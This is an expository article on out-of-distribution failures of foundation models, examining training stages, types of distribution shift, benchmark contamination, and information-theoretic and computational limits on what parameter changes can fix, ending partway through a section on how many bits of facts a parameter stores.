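# Out-of-distribution failures of foundation models and the limits of fixing them through parameters

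## What distribution shift means for a model trained in stages

An out-of-distribution (OOD) failure is an error that a machine-learning model makes on an input unlike its training data. Statisticians have studied such failures for decades, but they are harder to define for foundation models, the large neural networks behind today's chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe these as networks that developers train on massive and diverse data and then adapt to many different tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, claim that no change to a foundation model's parameters can fix some of its OOD failures. Whether that is right depends partly on what "out of distribution" means for a model trained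 in several stages, each on different data.

### Parameters and training stages

A foundation model is a function that maps an input x to an output y. For a language model, both are text. Its parameters, or weights, usually written θ, are the numbers inside the network that determine the output for each input. The Olmo 3 language models from the Allen Institute for AI have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure.

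Olmo 3 is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released every dataset they used, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, academic PDFs and similar sources, and training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. The model then goes through a shorter "midtraining" run on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering, followed by a run on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice at answering requests.

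Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Olmo 3 then goes through preference training, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well.

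These stages use very different amounts of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 23.7 terabytes of data for pretraining, 600 gigabytes for the middle stages and 180 gigabytes for post-training, so post-training accounts for less than one percent of the total. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. A request can easily resemble thousands of pretraining documents without resembling any fine-tuning example.

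### The classical picture

Textbook theory uses one training distribution P and one test distribution Q, each of which assigns a probability to every pair of an input x and its correct output y. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes a model's error under Q as its error under P plus an extra term for the change in distribution. Ordinary learning theory bounds the gap between a model's error on a finite sample and its error under P. It can't bound the extra term without an assumption about how P and Q are related, and the standard types of distribution shift are such assumptions.

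Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting them to outputs does not, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog". Under label shift, the outputs change in frequency but the inputs that go with each output look the same as before, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x|y) = Q(x|y). For example, a clinic sees far more flu during an epidemic, but with the usual symptoms. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). For example, the correct answer to "Which team does Messi play for?" changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023.

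Definitions of concept shift differ in borderline cases. Tamang and colleagues, who prefer the term "semantic shift", also include inputs whose correct label was never among the model's options, such as a fox shown to a dog-or-cat classifier.

To see why some assumption is unavoidable, suppose a region A of inputs never occurs under P but does occur under Q, and two possible worlds agree on everything outside A but assign opposite yes-or-no answers inside it. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any method that learns from those data alone produces the same model in both. For each input in A, that model is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one world it errs on at least half of A. Zhao calls this support mismatch. This impossibility result applies only where nothing else relates the answers in A to the answers elsewhere. It doesn't apply to arithmetic on unseen numbers,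 which follows the same rules as arithmetic on seen ones, but it does apply to predicting the winner of next year's election from last year's newspapers, which don't determine the result.

### Several training distributions, some of them hidden

The classical comparison needs a single distribution P that someone can inspect. Wang and colleagues replace P with a separate distribution Dₖ for each training stage k. An input x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under Dₖ "in some specified sense". For instance, its probability might fall below a threshold τₖ, or it might lie outside an estimate of the region the data cover. For the model as a whole, x is OOD if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters to the task.

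The phrase "in some specified sense" matters because every 500-word text has a minuscule probability. A raw threshold would put all long inputs out of distribution, so practical measures average over tokens instead. The definition also leaves open which stages matter to a task. Read loosely, it could make almost any input out of distribution for some stage, and the label would then predict very little. It is safer to name the stage each time.

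In reinforcement learning and preference training, the model helps to produce its own training data. People compare answers from one version of the model, and developers often fit a reward model to those comparisons to score later answers. Optimisation then moves the model towards different kinds of answers, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any that people compared. Zhao describes this as the alignment counterpart of covariate shift. Distribution shift can therefore arise during training, before deployment.

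Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. Olmo 3 is fully observable at every stage. So is Instella-MoE, a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers released data mixtures and checkpoints for each stage, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Such models are a minority. Many "open" models have downloadable weights but no public pretraining data, and proprietary models usually have neither.

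This matters for research as well as for labelling. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments on reinforcement learning had all started from models with undisclosed pretraining or midtraining data. If those data already included the test problems, an apparent gain from reinforcement learning might have another cause. They therefore trained a set of models by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, using prompts they had checked against the earlier stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) was similarly constrained, because only three of the six base models it compared (two OLMo models and Apertus) had checkpoints after each post-training stage, so the change could be followed step by step only for those three.

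A shift is compositional if the inputs in use differ from the relevant training data in several ways at once, as when a doctor asks about a new drug, for a patient group that the training data barely cover, in an unfamiliar format. Deployment is open-ended if nobody can list or bound the possible shifts at design time. Wang and colleagues infer that no method whose coverage is limited to a set fixed in advance can cover an open-ended deployment. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it does not rule out methods that learn general rules, because a general rule covers endlessly many inputs that nobody listed. How far trained models learn such rules is an empirical question.

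### Two failures traced through the stages

Wang and colleagues briefly mention a coding instruction in an unusual format that appears in the pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a user pastes in a bug report laid out as a table of inputs and expected outputs, and wants back only a patch in the terse notation that programmers use for changes to a file. The pretraining data contain plenty of code, bug reports and patches. Suppose also that the fine-tuning data consist of chatty requests followed by an explanation and a block of code. The model responds with four paragraphs of advice and a rewritten file.

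Nothing in this failure suggests that the model lacks programming knowledge. Asking for the same repair in an ordinary conversational format would test this. If the repair is now correct, the model had the knowledge but failed to follow the original instruction. A couple of examples in the prompt or a modest batch of fine-tuning data in the new format may then be enough to fix the problem, while more pretraining on code would target the wrong stage. A benchmark score would not have given much warning either. Zhao breaks an evaluation down into distributions of prompts, formats and scoring rules, and a model that does well on the benchmark's version of all three can still be given a different format in use.

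Real training stages overlap more than the example suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, and the fine-tuning table in *Alignment Pretraining* includes about 137,000 examples of following precise instructions. Because these data are open, one can check whether and where a given format occurs.

When a question is about an event after the training cutoff (the date of the latest material in the training data), the model lacks information that someone has to supply. Rephrasing the question does not help. Neither do examples of the desired format, because the model may already answer fluently and in the right format but get the facts wrong.

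The Messi question shows that this case fits the stage-aware definition poorly. The words "Which team does Messi play for?" are still very likely under the pretraining data, and only the answer has changed. Wang and colleagues define OOD by the probability of the input, which suits covariate shift, yet their main cases include questions about recent events, some of which are concept shift. The definition covers those only if "unlikely" applies to the question together with its correct answer, or together with the date it is asked. A question about a person or product that did not exist at the cutoff fits more easily, since the name itself is new.

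Two terms distinguish these cases. A model's knowledge boundary separates the facts it can state correctly without outside help from those it cannot. Its capability ceiling is the hardest version of a task that it can do reliably under a stated budget of steps and samples. The question about last week's news falls outside the knowledge boundary. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers involves no missing fact or strange format, so if a model fails at it, the task is above its capability ceiling, though a larger budget might raise that ceiling. If the model succeeds on the conversational version of the bug report, the bug report is within both limits.

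### If the corpus holds nearly everything, what is left outside it?

A sceptic could object that distribution shift is irrelevant to a model pretrained on much of the public web, because perhaps nothing a user types is really new to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true OOD data are hard to define for such models and uses a toy case instead. It trains a small character-level model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos. Typos should therefore be new to the model, and the experimenters can control how many it sees, though nobody would deploy a model like this.

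The best evidence for the sceptic comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched a one percent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for semantic duplicates of test problems. A training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The filters developers normally use to remove test items caught few of these duplicates; the best single filter removed 6.5%.

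The MBPP result is unsurprising, since any large body of code will contain a function that flattens a nested list. The CodeForces figure is more striking, and it is a lower bound. But harder CodeForces problems were less likely to have a duplicate, and the search found none for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short narratives. When the researchers added synthetic duplicates of some MuSR items to fine-tuning data, at a rate of 4 in 10,000, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on *other* MuSR items. So few duplicates should have had little effect if the corpus had already taught the model everything useful about MuSR. The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though Olmo 3 scored close to chance anyway on the benchmark used for comparison with MuSR.

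The sceptic is right that many supposedly new test problems are not new, and that high scores on them are weak evidence of generalisation. But inputs can still be OOD, for example when familiar content arrives in an unfamiliar form. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the surface of true and false statements with typos, inverted word order or translation. They then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell true statements from false. On the simplest dataset, with one Llama model, the classifiers began with an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The score fell as the wording became stranger, even though the facts had not changed, and the same decline appeared across four model families.

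### What anyone can check

When training data is open, researchers can partly check whether a prompt is out-of-distribution by searching the data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and several trillion tokens of training data, in about 4.5 seconds on average. Finding the same idea in other words takes far more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors to index 260 gigabytes, and at that pace the whole pretraining set would take around half a year. Searches by meaning have therefore covered only samples so far, whereas a verbatim search can cover all the data. Even a sample is better evidence than intuition, which is often the basis for calling a prompt out-of-distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the riddle of whether a pound of lead weighs more than a pound of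 feathers as an example of a prompt that training data may seldom contain. The riddle is old, and searching an open corpus would show how often it appears there.

When the training data are not public, researchers usually use perplexity as a proxy, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, per token. For a text of N tokens it is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it. Haller and colleagues used it to measure how strange their altered statements were, and they checked it on OLMo, where perplexity correlated strongly with counts of word sequences in its training corpus. Using it for models with hidden data assumes that they behave like OLMo. Every training stage also affects a post-trained model's probabilities, so high perplexity doesn't identify which stage an input is foreign to.

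A more direct approach is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's token probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. Earlier tests often compared old texts with recent ones, so a method could score well by detecting dates. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched training and non-training texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, so closely that a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. Of 18 methods, the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. On pretraining data, none of the 15 methods that need no labelled examples averaged much above 0.6. The methods also require token probabilities, which many commercial services do not return.

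The remaining option is to argue by analogy with open models. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark of unusual images, estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have an overlap of no more than 5% between their training data and the benchmark's image source, and it extends this conclusion to closed models. The extension may well be correct, but it assumes that closed developers collect roughly the same data as open ones, which outsiders cannot verify. The most secure example of out-of-distribution data for a closed model is an event after its training cutoff, provided that the developer has reported the date correctly and has not updated the model since.

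## The claim that some inputs lie beyond any change of parameters

Wang and colleagues argue that no change of parameters can fix some OOD failures, and their leading example is also events after the training cutoff. They conclude that developers need systems that can also look things up, run tools or hand a question to a person.

### The definition and the claim

The formal version uses a loss L, which measures how far an output is from the correct answer y, and a tolerance ε, which is the largest expected loss that still counts as success. For a set Θ of parameter settings, the reachable set is

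R_ε(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ has E[L(f_θ′(x), y)] ≤ ε}.

An input x is in the reachable set if at least one parameter setting in Θ handles it within the tolerance ε. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and ε is 0.05, that setting must answer x correctly at least 95% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then define Θ_feasible as the set of all settings that some practical adjustment could reach from the current parameters. They call the edge of the reachable set for Θ_feasible the parameter coverage ceiling, and the inputs beyond it "ceiling-bounded". They deliberately leave the definition of Θ_feasible loose. For test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model during deployment using the inputs it receives, Θ_feasible contains whatever a few small updates can reach. For full fine-tuning, it is much larger. They maintain that ceiling-bounded inputs exist even when Θ_feasible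 is defined as broadly as possible.

Their Claim 1 describes two classes of inputs that no change of parameters can handle. Some require information (such as facts that postdate pretraining or the contents of private documents) that the current parameters do not imply and that no method could derive from the data available at deployment. Others, such as exact arithmetic on long numbers or formal symbolic verification, require more computational precision than any feasible parameter setting can provide.

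Wang and colleagues write "we prove" in the abstract, but the body of the paper contains only what they call an "argument sketch". On missing information, they argue that an update can encode only what is in the data that produced it, and that unlabelled inputs at deployment do not contain the missing fact. On precision, they cite experiments in which trained networks fail at exact symbolic operations beyond a modest size, and add that formal lower bounds suggest a deeper cause than current training methods. They acknowledge that a fully rigorous treatment would have to define "target-side signal" (what a method can learn from deployment data) and "feasible" precisely. A sketch is normal in a position paper, but whether the claim is true depends on those two definitions.

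### For a single question, some setting nearly always works

The definition allows a different parameter setting for each input. Suppose someone asks a model for a locker's three-digit code, which is in a private document. For each of the 1,000 possible codes, some setting makes the model answer with that code, and one can find it by training the model on the question and that code until it repeats the pair. One of these settings gives the right answer, so the question is in the reachable set, although nobody without the document can tell which setting to use. A question about the product of two particular twenty-digit numbers is also in the set, since one could train the model on that one product.

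The definition excludes so little that every instance of the halting problem is in the reachable set. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Yet each individual case has a fixed yes-or-no answer, so either a model that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" gets it right.

Even restricted forms of fine-tuning can, in principle, reach such settings. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) studied fine-tuning that adds a correction of limited rank to each weight matrix (the rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction can act). They proved that for transformers, the networks behind most language models, corrections with a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token) can turn any model into any other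 of the same size. Practitioners usually choose far lower ranks, and the theorem gives no way to find the correction without already having the target model. But on a generous reading of "feasible", Θ_feasible then contains every model of that architecture and size.

The definition still excludes a few things. No parameter setting can predict a fair coin toss with an expected error below one half, or produce an answer longer than the model can output. Neither case is among the examples in Claim 1.

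Wang and colleagues could reply that "feasible" was never meant to include training on the answer. If Θ_feasible contains only the settings that training on the available data can produce, probably none of them will give the locker code. But a model trained without the document may still happen to answer 417 when the code is 417. Whether an input lies beyond the ceiling would then depend on luck, so a sound version of the claim has to average over the answers that might have been correct.

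Research on knowledge boundaries uses similar "at least one" definitions, but varies the wording of a question while keeping the parameters fixed. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024), a fact is inside a model's boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing of the question. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the parametric boundary, and contrasts it with an outward boundary that requires a correct answer under every phrasing tested. The "at least one" condition works as long as the phrasings only ask the question, but a phrasing that included the answer would put every fact inside the boundary. Similarly, training on the correct pair puts every input within reach of a parameter change under Definition 5.

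### Missing information

The claim about missing facts becomes much stronger once the parameters have to be *found* from data available before anyone reveals the answer. Let Y be the correct answer, equally likely to be any of M values. Let D be everything that influences the output: the training data from every stage, any data from deployment, the question itself, and the random numbers that training and sampling use. Suppose D is independent of Y. The model's answer Ŷ is a function of D, so it is independent of Y too, and

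P(Ŷ = Y) = Σ P(Ŷ = v) · P(Y = v) = (1/M) · Σ P(Ŷ = v) ≤ 1/M,

where the sums run over the M possible values v. The last step is an equality unless the model sometimes outputs something else, for example by declining to answer. With 1,000 possible codes, no parameter-based method is right more than 0.1% of the time on average. Neither the size of the model nor the training algorithm appears anywhere in the derivation.

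Much that is absent from the training data does not meet the independence condition. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's distinction between *arbitrary* facts, which a model can learn only from observations, and *systematic* facts, which follow from underlying rules. A locker code is arbitrary, while the product of two numbers that never appeared together is systematic, and the guessing bound does not apply to it. This distinction is one way to make "derivable" in Claim 1 precise. Many facts are in between. Last Tuesday's temperature in Madrid is not in any older training set, but decades of weather records narrow it down.

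Fano's inequality covers these partial cases. The mutual information I(Y; D) measures, in bits, how much the data reduce the uncertainty about the answer. For 1,000 equally likely answers, the uncertainty at the start is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. Because the answer reaches the model only through the data, I(Y; Ŷ) cannot exceed I(Y; D), a fact known as the data processing inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state the inequality for an error probability P_e as

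H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ H₂(P_e) + P_e · log₂(M − 1).

The left side is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing the guess. H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Someone who has the guess can first ask whether it is right, which resolves at most H₂(P_e) bits. The guess is wrong a fraction P_e of the time, and M − 1 candidates then remain.

Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler, slightly weaker form, P_e ≥ 1 − (I(Y; Ŷ) + 1)/log₂ M. For M = 1,000 and no information, this gives an error of at least 90%, while the full inequality gives the correct 99.9%. The table uses the full inequality and compares it with the case where the data only shorten the list of equally likely codes.

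| Information about the code | Lowest error that Fano's inequality allows | Error if the data only shorten the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 99.9% | 99.9% (1,000 codes left) |
| 1 bit | 83% | 99.8% (500 left) |
| 3 bits | 60% | 99.2% (125 left) |
| 6.64 bits | 25% | 90% (10 left) |
| 9.97 bits | 0% | 0% (1 left) |

The two columns differ because the same amount of information can be more or less useful for guessing. A clue that leaves ten candidates carries 6.64 bits, and a guess based on it is wrong 90% of the time. A rumour that gives the right code three times in four, and a random wrong one otherwise, carries almost the same amount of information, but repeating it is wrong only 25% of the time. Fano's inequality has to hold for both, so its lower bound on the error is often far below the actual error in a particular case.

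Accepting approximate answers loosens the limit. If any number within 10 of the true one counts as correct, a single guess covers up to 21 values, and the chance of success without information rises from 0.1% to at most 2.1%. Scarlett and Cevher prove a general result that effectively divides M by the number of values one answer can cover. Any claim about what lies beyond the limit therefore needs to specify a tolerance.

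*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a related bound for a whole body of facts. A model is calibrated, roughly, if statements that it generates with a given probability are true about that often. Kalai and Vempala showed that such a model generates false statements at least about as often as new text would contain facts missing from its training data. This rate can be estimated by the share of facts that occur exactly once in the data. If that share is 20%, about 20% of the facts in new text would be unseen. The paper also describes an impractical algorithm that is calibrated and errs at close to this rate, so the bound cannot be raised much in general. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the error terms make some versions of the bound vacuous when the corpus is large enough. A model can also avoid false statements of this type by only repeating facts it has seen, but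 then it is no longer calibrated.

Deployment data can also contain more than Wang and colleagues suggest. A user who asks "How will Messi's move to Inter Miami affect ticket prices?" gives the answer to another user's question about which team Messi plays for. A method that adapts to the stream of questions could learn this without labels. Claim 1 allows for this by excluding anything derivable from deployment data, but the accompanying sketch treats unlabelled inputs as never containing facts.

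None of this favours retrieval over training. The model can copy the locker code from a document that a search tool finds, or developers can fine-tune the model on that document, which puts the same information into its parameters. Either way the document becomes part of D, and the guessing bound no longer applies. Wang and colleagues write that for temporal knowledge retrieval is "the only solution within the formal model", but this holds only if the search index receives new documents and the training data do not. Their practical reasons are better. Fine-tuning is slow and expensive, can interfere with what the model already knows, and misses everything that appears after it ends. A search index also goes out of date, but updating it is usually much cheaper than retraining.

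### Capacity: many answers in one setting

Definition 5 allows a different parameter setting for every question, but a deployed model normally uses one setting for all its users. For example, a model with a single switch that makes it answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything has every yes-or-no question in its reachable set. On a list with equally many of both answers, however, either setting gets half of them wrong. A realistic requirement is that some single setting keeps the average error over the whole list within the tolerance.

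Counting the possible parameter settings gives a limit on how many arbitrary answers a model can store. Parameters that take up B bits have at most 2^B different settings. A list of N questions, each with M possible answers, has M^N possible answer keys. Each setting produces one key, so a model that can match every possible key needs 2^B ≥ M^N, or B ≥ N · log₂ M. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each make 112 billion bits, enough for at most about 11.2 billion random three-digit codes. If the list has 100 billion codes, the model has only 1.12 bits for each, and Fano's inequality puts the average error at 82% or more. Trained models store far fewer than 16 bits of facts per parameter, so the practical limit is lower.

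Limited capacity differs from missing information, because a developer who has the complete list of codes still cannot fit it into the model. Capacity is not part of Claim 1, and Definition 5 cannot express it because the definition applies to one input at a time. Yet limited capacity may be the most direct argument for a ceiling. Developers facing this limit can either enlarge the model or keep some of the facts outside it.

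Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a similar counting argument. They compare the number of possible truth functions with the number that programs of a fixed length can describe, and conclude that a finite model must get some facts wrong in an unbounded domain. This is correct for arbitrary facts but much less of a problem for systematic ones. For example, there are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, but a program of a few lines can multiply any of them.

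Mohsin and colleagues' estimate of how much data is needed to learn arbitrary facts is less reliable. For m independent yes-or-no facts, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, they give a minimum number of examples proportional to (m/ε²) · log(m/δ). But their proof uses a formula for how many examples are enough as if it gave the minimum required. If the examples sample the facts evenly and contain no errors, a learner that memorises each answer on first sight needs only about m · ln(m/δ) examples to see all of them. For a million facts and 99% confidence, that is roughly 18 million. With ε = 0.01, the unnecessary factor 1/ε² would multiply this by 10,000.

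### Computation: one procedure for every length

Multiplication requires no missing facts and little storage, so limits on information and capacity cannot explain a failure at it. It is also possible at any particular length. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, for example, takes a finite number of elementary steps, which a large enough network with suitable parameters can carry out. The claim about precision is substantive only if one parameter setting must work at *every* length. The question is then whether some θ′ keeps the error within ε for n-digit numbers, however large n is. A network that does a fixed amount of work before it answers will eventually do too little for a task that requires more work as the input grows, and results on circuit depth make this precise for certain tasks.

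The experiments that Wang and colleagues cite do not settle whether some inputs lie beyond any change of parameters. They show that models cannot reliably multiply long numbers with the parameters that training found, but better parameters might exist. A limit of training methods matters in practice, but a better method could remove it, unlike a limit on what any parameters can compute.

The answer also depends on what the model may do before it responds. A model does more computation the more intermediate steps it writes out, so its computation can grow with the problem. Wang and colleagues count this written reasoning, or chain of thought, as a form of decomposition, which they place outside the methods that only adjust the model. This classification is odd, because a model can be trained to work through a long multiplication without consulting anything outside itself. If written reasoning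 counts as part of what the parameters can produce, the case for a ceiling on precision is considerably weaker.

Some problems remain unsolvable no matter how long a model reasons. Mohsin and colleagues use the halting problem to show that every computable model gives wrong answers on infinitely many pairs of programs and inputs. If there were only finitely many errors, a finite table could correct them, and the model plus the table would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. A code interpreter or any other computable tool has the same limit, so this result is not an argument for adding tools.

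A more general theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) does not support Claim 1, though it can appear to. The paper uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory. It lists all the models that some program can generate as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all the possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer on sᵢ differs from the answer hᵢ gives. Every model on the list is therefore wrong somewhere, but each fails on its own input, whereas an input is ceiling-bounded only if every feasible setting fails on it. The truth is also constructed specifically to contradict the list, and there is no particular reason why ordinary questions should behave like that.

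*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the theorem so that a single definition of the truth makes every computable model fail on infinitely many inputs. It also proves that these failures can be as rare as one likes, which is possible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, suppose each positive integer i is drawn with probability 1/2^i. Infinitely many integers are greater than 30, but the chance of drawing one of them is less than one in a billion.

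The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a "rote memorizer", which stores the question-answer pairs it has seen and returns an empty string for anything else. Given enough correct examples, it has seen nearly every short question, and long questions are rare. It needs an enormous number of examples, because a 27-letter alphabet allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. They offer the memorizer only as a proof device, and show that without further assumptions about language, no method does much better in the worst case.

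Their theorem assumes that training examples and later questions come from the same distribution, so its guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, and it does not refute Wang and colleagues. But it does show that infinitely many failures need not be a practical problem. Whether a computational ceiling matters depends on how often users send inputs beyond it.

### Will scaling close the gaps?

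Wang and colleagues accept that scaling improves many kinds of OOD behaviour, but they give three replies to the objection that larger models trained on more data will stop failing on these inputs. First, they argue that returns are diminishing on the failures of most practical concern, since hallucination (fluent but false output) has not disappeared and has become more sophisticated in some settings. Second, they argue that improving the model alone cannot, by definition, solve questions about recent events and other missing facts. Third, they regard systems that use outside resources as a separate direction of progress that remains useful even where scaling helps.

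The point about diminishing returns is empirical, and they give no measurements for it. Hallucination persists, but that does not show how fast it is declining. The last reply is reasonable but compatible with the objection, because two methods can both be useful even if either would eventually be enough alone.

The reply about missing facts is correct if the data stay fixed, since the guessing bound holds for a model of any size. In practice, scaling usually comes with newer data, and a model trained next year will be trained on this year's news. There will always be a gap between the training cutoff and the present, but the facts that fall in it keep changing. Private documents are a more lasting example, because no amount of public data will reveal the locker code. A bigger model may also make better use of information already in its data, such as a fact that occurs only once.

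Scaling helps more with the other limits. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the number of arbitrary facts that the counting bound allows. A larger network can also do longer computations before it answers, although some problems will always need more than any fixed amount of computation.

Mohsin and colleagues argue more strongly against scaling. They define a coverage ratio, the number of facts in the training data divided by the number of facts in the world, and note that it approaches zero if the world's facts grow without limit and the corpus does not. This is true, but the ratio is a poor guide to how often a model will fail because it gives every fact equal weight. People ask about football clubs far more often than about locker codes, so a model that knows a tiny share of all facts might still answer most of the questions it receives.

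One can also argue for systems with several components on the grounds that they are more efficient. This claim is more modest than the claim that there are things a single model cannot do, and it is easier to test. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues reject the view that scaling one model is the only route to artificial general intelligence, and contrast the constraints on optimising a single learner with the efficiency of systems made of many agents.

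### What an ideal model could do with fine-tuning

A theorem by Yuan (2022), in *On the Power of Foundation Models*, seems to contradict the ceiling outright. Yuan uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that describes objects through the relations, or arrows, between them, to work out what a foundation model could do if it had learned its pretraining task perfectly. The objects are the inputs the model can tell apart, and the arrows are the relations that the pretraining task teaches. For a language model, an arrow runs from one text to another if adding words to the first can produce the second. A downstream task assigns an output to every object in a way that respects the arrows.

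Yuan proves that when the parameters are frozen, a prompt can make the model solve a task if and only if the task is "representable". This means that some object P is already related to every input X in such a way that comparing the two gives the task's answer for X. The best prompt is then P. Yuan's example is a vision model pretrained to detect whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This pretraining guarantees only that the model learns about rotation. The model may learn other things too, but nothing guarantees that a prompt can get it to classify images by content.

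In Yuan's framework, an ideal model can be fine-tuned, with enough resources, to solve every task that respects the structure it has learned. This includes mapping all inputs to the same output, which Yuan shows prompting cannot do.

The result is compatible with a limit on information, because "enough resources" includes enough training data for the new task. A developer who has those data already has the answers that are missing in the locker example. The theorem also ignores limits on capacity and computation, since it assumes that the added network learns the required function perfectly. Yuan calls it a raw upper bound under strong assumptions, and notes that in practice people usually fine-tune with a small network. However, an "ideal" model only needs to have mastered its own pretraining task, which is feasible for a dataset of, say, 100,000 sentences.

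Yuan's theorem, like a generous reading of Definition 5, establishes that a suitable function exists but not how to find it. Unlike Definition 5, it restricts fine-tuning to training a new network on top of the original model's internal representations while the original model stays frozen. If pretraining has given two inputs the same representation, the new network must treat them alike, even if their correct answers differ. Only a change to the original parameters could separate them.

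## How facts are stored, recalled and misreported

A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show what training puts into them. For facts, researchers have measured this fairly directly. For example, the rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each time a training document mentions this, training slightly raises the probability of "Boardwalk" after the preceding words. The parameters have to keep this association while training continues on trillions of other tokens. Later, a user's question has to elicit it, although the question may look nothing like the original document. If either step fails, the model may name some other club in the same confident tone.

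### How many bits a parameter holds

Nobody knows how much information a collection of web pages contains, so it is hard to say what share of it a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating records of fictional people. Each person received a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and pronoun. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so a complete record contains log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6, bits. A program turned the records into short English biographies with varied wording, and the researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies.

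They then looked at the probabilities that a trained model gave to the words that carry facts, ignoring the rest of each sentence. Suppose a model gives the right birth city a probability of one half. Identifying one of 200 possible cities takes 7.6 bits, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored 6.6 bits. Adding up these amounts for everyone in the data, plus a few bits for each name, and dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

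In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models in the style of GPT-2, an early language model, on random strings. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string 704. No rule connects the tokens, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured memorisation as the number of bits saved when the trained model's predictions are used to compress the data. As they added strings, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

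A likely reason the two estimates differ is that they count different things. The measurement on random strings counts every memorised token, whereas a model that stores biographies also uses some of its parameters for names, grammar and stock phrases, and has to attach each value to a person so that many different sentences can prompt the model to recall it. Quantisation, which means rounding the parameters to fewer bits, is a less likely reason. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier figure as an estimate from quantisation, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from unrounded models and used quantisation as a separate check. Rounding to 8 bits barely reduced storage, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

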